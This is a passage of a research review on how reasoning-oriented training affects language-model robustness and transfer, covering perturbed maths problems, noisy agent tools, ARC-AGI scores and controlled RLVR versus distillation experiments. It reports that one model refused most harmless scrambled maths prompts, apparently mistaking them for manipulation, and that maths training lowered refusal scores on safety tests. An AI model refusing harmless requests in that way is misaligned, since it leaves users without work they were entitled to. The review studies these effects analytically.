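Mathematics allows cleaner tests of robustness because a researcher can alter the text of a problem and still know the right answer. The mildest alteration is to change the numbers. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) did this automatically for school word problems, keeping the solution steps the same and the numbers small. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B). On GSM8K, a popular set of problems that take two to eight steps, accuracy fell by 12 to 26 percentage points. On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, most accuracy scores stayed near or above 98%.

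Some of the fall on GSM8K may come from how the researchers chose the problems. They altered only those that a model had already solved. A few of these correct answers will have been lucky, so accuracy would probably have dropped a little even if the models had retried the original problems. The results are still a reason to distrust a high GSM8K score as a guide to performance on new arithmetic problems. They don't show whether reasoning-oriented training makes models more or less sensitive to changes in the numbers, because the study did not compare models with and without it.

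Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME in 13 ways without changing the numbers. Some versions reversed the order of the words or the letters within each word. Others mixed two problems together, replaced words with their opposites and supplied a key, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid. Nearly every prompt explained how to undo the change, and a person with pen and paper could have recovered the original problem exactly.

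Accuracy fell by an average of 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, both open reasoning models. The closed models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 3% and 8%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but this was because it refused to answer most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to mistake the scrambled text for an attempt at manipulation. Better mathematical reasoning would not fix these refusals, though they still leave the user without an answer.

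All the models handled the vocabulary changes fairly well. The open models struggled most when the alteration broke words into separate characters. Scrambled letters produce unfamiliar tokens, which the model has to reassemble. The direction of the text also mattered. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%, respectively.

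Golikov and colleagues' claim that their alterations keep the difficulty constant is true only of the mathematics, because the model must also decode the text, which can be hard for it. The researchers limited responses to 32,000 tokens and counted any that reached the limit as wrong. On one task, with the text written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B used an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects failures to decode the problems as well as failures to reason about them.

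Reasoning-oriented training does not guarantee robustness, since some models in the study lost half their accuracy despite having it. The study tested only reasoning models, so its results cannot show whether the training helped. An ordinary version of the same model might have lost more accuracy or less. The difference between open and closed models is equally hard to interpret, because the two groups also differ in size, pretraining and much else.

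The same study found that a model's earlier working can interfere with its later reasoning. Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated problems in one prompt, without scrambling them, and scored only the last. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on the final problem when they had worked through others first. The closed models held up better. In the open models that the researchers could inspect, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers still went to the earlier problems. This does not prove that the misplaced attention caused the errors, but it suggests that long traces may make models more fragile in some ways, as well as protecting them in others.

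### Noisy users and broken tools

Many models now work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as search engines and databases. Their inputs are often faulty. A user may give contradictory instructions or change the subject, and a tool may fail or return incomplete or false data.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds problems like these to existing tests of agents while keeping every task solvable. Across 24 models, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. Faulty tools lowered accuracy more than difficult users did. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a model can often guess what a confused user meant, but can get facts about the outside world only through its tools.

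They also report that thinking models were less robust than non-thinking models in most scenarios. In the reasoning traces, they found that thinking models often treated noise as an important clue and built elaborate arguments to explain it. They attribute this to training data from which developers had carefully removed such noise. Training only on problems where every detail matters does little to teach a model to ignore irrelevant details.

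The explanation is plausible, but a model with a smaller drop is not necessarily the better choice. Suppose noise lowers one model's score from 90% to 70% and another's from 50% to 45%. The second model is more robust by both of the usual measures, since it loses 5 points instead of 20, or 10% of its original score instead of 22%. But the first model still solves far more of the noisy tasks, so most users would want it. Comparing drops can also make weak models look robust, because they have few correct answers to lose. The size of the drop is still useful as an indication of how far a model's score on clean tasks overstates what a user will get in practice.

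Wang and colleagues also compared groups made up of different models. A better test of thinking is to look at models that appear in both groups. On τ²-bench, a test of conversations in which the agent uses tools, faulty tools had these effects on four of them:

| Model | Without thinking | Share lost | With thinking | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 57% → 34% | 40% | 87% → 56% | 36% |
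| GLM-4.6 | 74% → 48% | 35% | 75% → 56% | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 71% → 48% | 32% | 73% → 57% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% → 31% | 45% | 58% → 31% | 47% |

Six of the eight models tested with and without thinking lost a smaller share of their score with thinking. Qwen3-Max lost more points with thinking (31, against 23 without), but it started so much higher that it still lost a smaller share and did much better under noise.

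Across the study's noisy tests, the thinking version lost a smaller share in 24 of the 40 comparisons and a larger share in 15, with one tie. Many of these differences are no bigger than the variation between runs, so the results don't establish that thinking makes agents more robust, though they do count against the claim that it generally makes them less robust.

The way Wang and colleagues created the noise could also have put thinking models at a disadvantage. They searched for the noise that did the most damage to a strong model, such as OpenAI's o3, and noise that works well against one reasoning model might work well against others. But o3 itself had one of the smallest drops in the study with faulty tools, from 70% to 57% on τ²-bench.

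Some inputs are designed to mislead a model. According to Zhao and colleagues, there is strong evidence that reasoning models are less susceptible to malicious requests, especially when they use more compute per answer. But if Golikov and colleagues are right about why Claude refused the scrambled mathematics problems, training a model to resist manipulation can also make it reject harmless requests that look strange. A fair test of this robustness therefore needs to include unusual but harmless requests as well as hostile ones.

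### Everyday logic

Reasoning-oriented training relies heavily on mathematics and code, where words such as "if" and "or" have stricter meanings than they do in conversation. When a host says that you may have cake or fruit, most people conclude that they may have cake. Standard formal logic does not allow that inference, but it does allow some that most people would reject. For example, it follows from the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside.

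In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 such inferences, 20 for each of ten patterns. The models included two pairs, from the OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3 families, each with a reasoning version and an instruct version of the same base model. They told the instruct versions to reason step by step before answering, so both models in a pair could write out their working. The scores are the share of answers that agreed with everyday judgement.

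| Kind of inference | OLMo reasoning | OLMo instruct | Qwen3 reasoning | Qwen3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid in logic, accepted in everyday use | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Invalid in logic, rejected in everyday use | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Valid in logic, rejected in everyday use | 22.5% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 66.7% |
| Invalid in logic, accepted in everyday use | 34.6% | 47.9% | 40.0% | 55.4% |

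The reasoning models and their instruct counterparts agreed when formal logic and everyday judgement did, but the reasoning models followed formal logic more often when the two conflicted. This comparison is better controlled than most in this section because both models in each pair had the same starting point. Their training after that differed, however, so learning to write long traces may not be the only cause of the difference.

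Many of the answers scored as wrong are correct in formal logic, and the prompt asked whether one statement followed from another, so the lower scores don't simply reflect mistakes. Ozeki and colleagues based their everyday labels on well-known examples from logic, philosophy and linguistics, and acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the individual items against the judgements of large numbers of people.

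The effect of clearer instructions suggests that the training changed how the models interpret questions by default more than it removed their ability to interpret them intuitively. When the researchers asked for everyday, intuitive interpretations, the Qwen3 reasoning model's agreement with everyday judgement on the conflicting cases rose from 28% to 76%. The OLMo reasoning model rose from 31% to 75%, overtaking its instruct counterpart, which reached 64%. The two gpt-oss reasoning models also improved, but only to about 50%. Asking a model to decide which kind of reasoning suited the question worked much less reliably.

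A user who knows about this default can often correct for it by adding a sentence to the prompt, but most people would not think to do so. An assistant that does not infer from "you may take the train" that staying at home is also allowed has become less useful for ordinary conversation, even if it would do better in a logic exam.

### Puzzles built to be new

The altered problems above are still based on familiar ones, whereas the ARC-AGI tests, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, use tasks that a solver cannot have practised. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 gives a few examples of a grid of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training. The organisers keep some tasks private so that the answers cannot leak into training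 data.

OpenAI's o3 scored only 3% when Chollet and colleagues described the test in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking, had reached 37.6% at a cost of $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

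Scores on ARC-AGI-3 followed the same pattern in less time. The test places a model in an unfamiliar environment, like a simple game without instructions, where it has to discover the rules by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November.

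ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. A model probably could not do this without room to write out its working. These results show that reasoning models can succeed on problems they have not met before.

These scores do not show how much of the progress came from reasoning training. The models that scored 3% and 95.8% were released about a year and a half apart, and OpenAI has not published a version of either without the reasoning stage of its training. Better pretraining, larger models, practice with tools and longer answers could all have contributed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* draws a line through each model's results at different levels of reasoning, and these lines typically rise with more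 reasoning and then flatten. This is evidence that more thinking time helps up to a limit, but each line follows a single trained model, so it does not isolate the effect of training.

Private test sets prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still create thousands of similar puzzles and train on those. The model would then be familiar with the type of task, even if each test puzzle was new to it. Without knowing what each company trained on, outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score reflects a general ability to handle new types of task.

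The software around the model also has a large effect on scores. The standard setup for ARC-AGI-3 lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize explains that a second setup uses the model developer's own features to preserve hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. With those features, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the cost of the test fell from $26,000 to $19,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 70.3% to 100%.

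An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was even more sensitive. It scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of cutting it off tripled the score. Neither change involved training.

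OpenAI argues that its own setup is fairer because it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning preserved. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, so that it can compare models fairly. Both positions are reasonable, since the two setups measure different things. But the low score on the official setup is still informative about robustness, because GPT-5.6 Sol had learned to work under one set of conditions and its performance fell by about two-thirds when they changed.

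### Work without an answer key

ARC puzzles are new, but they are short and have a definite solution. Most professional work is longer, and people may disagree about what a good result looks like. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own staff's work and published the results in November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

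GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-2 but averaged 65% when Epoch AI's staff graded its work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two models are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble identifying the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. One possible reason they don't revise research reports the way they backtrack on mathematics problems is that reports have no automatic checker, so RLVR cannot reward revisions to them. Epoch AI's test doesn't establish this, but the explanation fits what the models did.

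The standard was demanding, and the tasks came from a single organisation that specialises in studying AI, so other employers might get better or worse results. The test shows how far strong reasoning models can fall short on open-ended work. But it did not compare models with and without reasoning-oriented training, so the models might have done much worse without that training.

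## Does training on mathematics and code help in other domains?

Researchers can test transfer directly with open models by training a base model on mathematics alone and comparing it with the original in other domains.

### Mathematics problems, two ways of training

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy received 140 steps of RLVR with GRPO. The other learned by reasoning distillation from correct solutions generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

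| Average score | Base model | Distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Four other reasoning tests (science, code, planning, healthcare exams) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Four tests that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for RLVR in the second row, but the four scores average 51.0%.)

Both methods greatly improved mathematics scores, but the distilled model did much worse on the tests that need little reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, and from 35.7% to 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks whether an answer contains made-up information. The RLVR model improved slightly on IFEval and by five percentage points on HaluEval.

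The distilled model had also picked up habits that did not suit the task. When asked for a resignation email, it produced 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, including many instances of "wait" and "hmm". The RLVR model produced 14 such tokens. Some of this difference may come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each update and was 50 times as high for distillation.

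The gain on other reasoning tests is less certain than it looks in the table. Most of it comes from ACPBench, the planning test, where the base model scored 10.7% and the RLVR model 65.4%. Cheng and colleagues, whose scaling curves appeared earlier, measured the same base model at 54.3% on ACPBench. The base model could probably already solve many of these problems, and the first evaluation failed to draw out or recognise its answers. The average gain on the other three tests is 9.5 points for RLVR and 0.9 for distillation.

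Huan and colleagues also devised a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

A positive index means that performance elsewhere rose along with mathematics. Its size is hard to interpret, because a small gain in mathematics makes the index very large. A second distilled model, trained on answers that Qwen3-32B produced without thinking, barely improved on the AIME but scored 741.5 on the index for other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for the RLVR model.

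The sign of the index is more useful. On tests that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine distilled models in the paper's wider comparison and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning. But seven of the nine distilled models started from versions that already followed instructions, so they had more ability to lose than the reinforcement learning models, which started from plain pretrained versions. One pair avoids this difference because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on the same broad set of problems. The index was −56.6 for the distilled model and +38.9 for the one trained by reinforcement learning, which supports the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

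### Learning a skill or learning how to answer

Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on one category of puzzle at a time. They then tested each version on other categories.

Training on algorithmic tasks more than doubled the algebra score, from 23.8% to 52.9%, and raised the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised the algebra score to 45.6%. The paper reports these gains as 29.1%, 22.3% and 21.8%, but they are percentage points.

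Training in one category sometimes lowered scores in another. Training on algebra or games lowered the score on ARC-style grid puzzles by about two percentage points, from 6.5%, and training on logic slightly lowered the score on games.

Some of these gains may come from learning how to present an answer. During training, the model earned a reward of up to 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for correct formatting. The published scores count only accuracy, but formatting can still affect them because a checker may miss a correct answer that the model has put in the wrong place. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the rapid early rise in reward to formatting, but they did not measure how much formatting contributed to final accuracy.

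Two results look especially likely to include such an effect. The geometry score started at almost zero, which could mean that the model rarely gave an answer the checker could read. The model trained on games improved little at games but gained almost 22 points in algebra. A general habit, such as working carefully or answering in the expected form, explains the algebra gain better than a skill specific to games.

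Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, show how much formatting can affect a benchmark score. They trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by RLVR. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after RLVR, although the training included none of those problems. The researchers explain that the original model scored so low largely because it did not follow the answer template.

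They consider GSM8K a better test of reasoning because the original model already gave its answers in the right format. The original model scored 83%, compared with 82% after imitation and 88% after RLVR. The 5-point gain is believable evidence of transfer, but it is a tenth of the gain on MATH-500, and both tests are in mathematics.

Stojanovski and colleagues also tested the trained models on outside benchmarks. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematical puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K both models gained half a point, less than the margin of error. The amount of transfer evidently depends on the base model as well as the training data.

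### The same problems on two base models

Cheng and colleagues examined that dependence more thoroughly. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. Gemma-3-12B-IT is a 12-billion-parameter Google model that had already been trained to follow instructions. Each model had 200 steps of GRPO, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. A third run, the mixed one from the scaling curves, added programming problems to Qwen's training.

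They tested the results on four mathematics benchmarks and 14 others. These are the scores on 13 of the 18:

| Test | Qwen: base | Qwen: maths | Qwen: maths and code | Gemma: base | Gemma: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
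| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Science (university science) | 42.2 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
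| IFEval (precise instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing when it should) | 29.4 | 21.0 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 25.6 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing when it should) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

After training on mathematics alone, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 other tests. Qwen improved in science and planning and became worse at calling tools, while Gemma did the reverse. Cheng and colleagues attribute such differences to changes in which problem-solving strategies each model prefers. The two models also started from different stages of training. Gemma had already received instruction training, which may have left less for RLVR to add. Its average gain on the four mathematics tests was only about 2 points, compared with 12 for Qwen.

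The average effect outside mathematics is small. Qwen gained 3.4 points on average across the 14 tests, but nearly all of that came from a 42-point gain on CoQA. Without CoQA, Qwen gained 0.5 points on average and Gemma lost 1.1. CoQA scores answers by their word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model can raise its score by answering more briefly. Qwen's gain there does not necessarily mean that it understands passages much better.

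Both models became worse at IFEval, HaluEval and the two safety tests. Gemma lost 1 to 2 points on each test, which could be chance, but Qwen lost 6 to 9. The earlier evidence that reasoning models are better at resisting malicious requests came from models whose developers had also trained them in other ways. In this experiment, training on mathematics alone made Qwen less likely to refuse when it should.

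Individual responses illustrate some of the losses. One ToolUse task was to give five facts about axolotls, with sources. The original Qwen model wrote one correct tool request. After training, it wrote the same request, then made up further turns of the exchange and repeated the request, so the grader marked it wrong. In a HaluEval question, the model was given a passage dating *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s and had to judge the claim that another magazine, *First for Women*, had started earlier. The original model recognized that the claim was false, but the trained model accepted it. A developer could probably correct the first error, a failure to stop, with a little more training. The second is an error of judgement on a very simple comparison.

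Adding programming problems to Qwen's training raised its CodeContests score by a further 6.6 points but its LiveCodeBench score by only 1.4. On DELTA, a third programming test, Qwen scored 11.4% both before any training and after training on mathematics and code. As in the scaling curves, the AIME score improved most, although programming problems made up less than a tenth of the training set. The run with both mathematics and code recovered some of the losses on the safety tests, but it did worse than the mathematics-only run on ToolUse and IFEval. The paper gives no error margins for these scores, and repeating either run might have produced different results.

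#### A near-repeat with different results

Cheng and colleagues' mathematics-only run on Qwen is almost a repeat of Huan and colleagues' experiment, with the same base model and algorithm and nearly the same problems, but the results differ considerably. Huan and colleagues' model scored 55.7% on AIME, and its scores rose by 0.8 points on IFEval and 5.0 points on HaluEval. Cheng and colleagues' model scored 33.1% on AIME, and its scores fell by 6.6 points on IFEval and 6.7 points on HaluEval.

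Scores on LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond rose in both studies, though by less in the second, so RLVR seems to improve programming and science fairly dependably for this base model. Its effect on following instructions and judging facts changed direction between these two very similar experiments, so that effect is not dependable.

Distillation caused more forgetting in both studies. Cheng and colleagues trained both models on 40,000 of Qwen3-32B's solutions. Qwen then did worse on ten of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma did worse on all 14. But distillation also gave Qwen its best scores on the AIME (63.0%) and GPQA Diamond (56.1%), well above its scores after RLVR. A developer who wanted only those abilities would have preferred the distilled model.

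Some of the distilled models' scores are too low to be evidence of lost knowledge. Both models scored 0.0% on Science, which is multiple-choice, and on HaluEval, which has yes-or-no questions, so guessing would have scored higher. Cheng and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens on Science, ToolUse and the safety tests, and the distilled models may have reached that limit before they finished reasoning. HaluEval had a much higher limit, so the models probably answered in a form the grader did not accept. These are still failures for anyone who needs answers in a set form, but they may be easier to fix than lost knowledge.

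### Finished models in medicine

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 finished models on medical tasks, a field far from contest mathematics. Its 30 benchmarks include answering exam questions, calculating dosages and risks, and correcting clinical notes. Where a developer had released both reasoning and instruct versions of a model, the reasoning version usually did better.

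The exception was Mistral's Ministral family, whose reasoning versions did worse than their instruct counterparts on almost every dataset, sometimes by a wide margin. Warner and colleagues could not tell why, but they suggest several possible causes: forgetting, overfitting, too little reasoning training, a problem with the rewards, or large differences in the other data used to train the two versions.

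The last of these possibilities weakens all such comparisons, including those in which the reasoning version wins. Developers may use different examples, reward models and amounts of training for the two versions, since they do not usually make a reasoning model by adding one stage to the instruct model. If the reasoning version saw more medical text, its advantage in medicine would be weak evidence of transfer from mathematics. Comparing finished models does show how the models available to users perform, and the Ministral result shows that a "reasoning" label does not guarantee better performance in a specialist field.

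The controlled experiments give only a little support for transfer to medicine. Scores on HEAD-QA, which uses questions from healthcare certification exams, rose by 2.6 points after RLVR in Huan and colleagues' study and by 0.9 in Cheng and colleagues'. But Cheng and colleagues scored it by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, without letting it write out any reasoning. The reasoning models in *Medmarks* could write at length, which may explain much of their advantage. In the same suite, OpenAI's gpt-oss models improved on almost every dataset when they moved from medium to high reasoning effort, with no change in training.

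Training on the target field can also improve a model's results there. On the suite's automatically checkable tasks, MedGemma 27B, Google's adaptation of Gemma 3 for medicine, had an average win rate of 0.502 against other models, compared with 0.461 for the original Gemma 3.

### From coding agents to other agents

Many of the tasks developers use to train agents involve programming. Skills such as planning a long job and checking the result should be useful in other domains too. The published evidence is encouraging, but most of it covers work closely related to programming.

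*Terminal-Universe* (2026) comes closest to a test of transfer from coding. It fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 10,300 recorded attempts at software engineering tasks and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent completes varied jobs by typing commands. The average score rose from 47.0% to 50.0%. Scores rose with both of the harnesses tested (the software that connects a model to its tools), but with one of them the 3.2-point gain was smaller than the 3.9-point spread reported for the model's score before fine-tuning. The model was trained by imitation, so the result does not show what reinforcement learning would have done.

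Training on terminal tasks may carry over too. *ReTerm* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to recover from its errors in terminal tasks, and reports improvements with harnesses and types of task not used in training.

A larger experiment tested transfer in the other direction, from office work to code. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B by reinforcement learning on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, with a program to check each result. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model gained 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding test of work on real codebases.

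In the experiment, the trained model reread less of what it had already seen, wrote shorter changes, and ran formal tests in nearly double the share of its attempts. These are general working habits, so they could explain the gain. This remains a hypothesis, as the paper acknowledges, because the experiment did not isolate which features of the tasks taught the habits.

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested the same trained model more widely. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. On a test of calling software functions, its score on multi-turn conversations rose from 57.1% to 62.1%, but its scores on two other parts fell slightly. All these results come from a single training run and have no confidence intervals. Surge AI, which ran the SWE-Bench Pro study, sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such tasks are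 widely useful.

Other agent training has caused forgetting. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a simulated household and a simulated laboratory. In preliminary experiments, scores in the unseen environments fell as the score in the training environment rose.

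Letting the model think step by step during training and testing helped preserve its performance in the unseen environments, though it did not improve its score in the training environment. A developer who measured only the trained task would therefore see no benefit from the extra tokens. The result is unusually direct evidence that reasoning can protect against the effects of narrow training.

### Training on many domains at once

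A developer that wants a model to do well in several domains can train on all of them instead of relying on transfer. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes two approaches. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 learned several domains together through mixed reinforcement learning. The developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained a separate model for each domain, then combined these models by merging their parameters or by distillation. According to the paper, the reports on these models contain little analysis of how the domains affect one another.

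*Harmony in Diversity* (2026) trains a single model on a mixture of 20,000 prompts, with 5,000 each in mathematics and code, 4,000 in science, and 3,000 each in tool use and safety. Its science and tool-use data come from the same collections that Cheng and colleagues used to test transfer. A developer who trains directly on these domains does not have to rely on transfer to them, but has to build or buy a checker for each one.

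Some domains have no simple way to check answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) replaced half of a model's mathematics prompts with chat prompts and scored both halves with a reward model. The model kept its gains in mathematics while making most of the available gains on open-ended tasks.

Developers can also add domains in stages. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a model that was first trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions, then to use tools on about 2,000 synthetic tasks. After the tool-use training, its scores on two outside tests of tool use rose by 7.8 and 9.8 points, while its results in mathematics, science, programming and instruction following stayed level or rose slightly. Qwen, by contrast, lost ability in other areas after training on mathematics alone. The two cases differ too much in training order and starting model to attribute the contrast to the choice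 of tasks, but *Rufus-Air* shows that a model can learn something new without forgetting what it learned before.

### What the experiments support at their scale

Both studies that trained only on mathematics found that RLVR made Qwen3-14B-Base better at programming and science. Training on office tasks or tool use also improved performance on related agent tasks. These gains are hard to explain if the models only memorised answers to one kind of problem. But Gemma got worse at science and planning, so the benefit does not extend to every model. There is also no good reason to expect more mathematics training to help a model follow exact instructions or refuse appropriately.

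The mathematics and puzzle experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues' runs each produced about 1.6 million rollouts, less than a third as many as the run that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model. Short runs cannot show whether longer training would develop a more general skill or make the model more specialised in its training tasks.

Commercial developers often follow reasoning training with further stages, as DeepSeek-AI did for DeepSeek-R1. These stages could repair the losses that Cheng and colleagues measured, so a finished commercial model may not have them.

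## Does the training create new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

When RLVR on mathematics improves a model's programming, the model may have learned something new, or it may just be more likely to use a method it already knew. If RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable, a developer may be able to get the same improvement more cheaply with another method, and the base model limits what any amount of RLVR can achieve. If RLVR adds abilities that the base model lacks, methods that only draw out existing ones can't replace it.

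Most researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, then comparing the share of problems each model solves at least once. They count any problem the base model solves this way as within its abilities.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.01. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.

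| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 45.0% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50.0% |

The trained model does better than the base model with up to four attempts, but worse with five or more. With 1,000 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model never solves the second.

RLVR can cause such a loss without ever penalising a correct answer. With 16 rollouts, the base model has only a 15% chance of solving the second problem at least once. Otherwise, every rollout fails and the problem provides no learning signal for standard GRPO. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make other methods more likely and the rare method that would have worked less likely.

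### The case for reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared coverage before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained models had higher coverage with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

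Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR helps a model find correct answers more efficiently but does not produce fundamentally new reasoning patterns. They treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound on what the trained model could achieve with one attempt. Models trained with six different reinforcement learning algorithms all scored more than 40 points below it. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

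With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck. To check, the researchers read the working on problems solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, and 24 of them had at least one valid solution, so luck explains little of its coverage there. On the AIME, it had valid working for five of the six problems that the researchers could judge clearly, but that sample is tiny. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems.

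Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved considerably more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was given. A teacher model can supply reasoning that the student would hardly ever produce on its own.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training. They planted mistakes in worked problems and trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to detect the mistakes. The probes did about equally well at every point, so RLVR apparently had not made the model's internal representation of mistakes clearer.

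In the same run, GSM8K accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take the high pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That explains the initial 94.5% well, but not the 2.4-point increase.

### The case for new abilities

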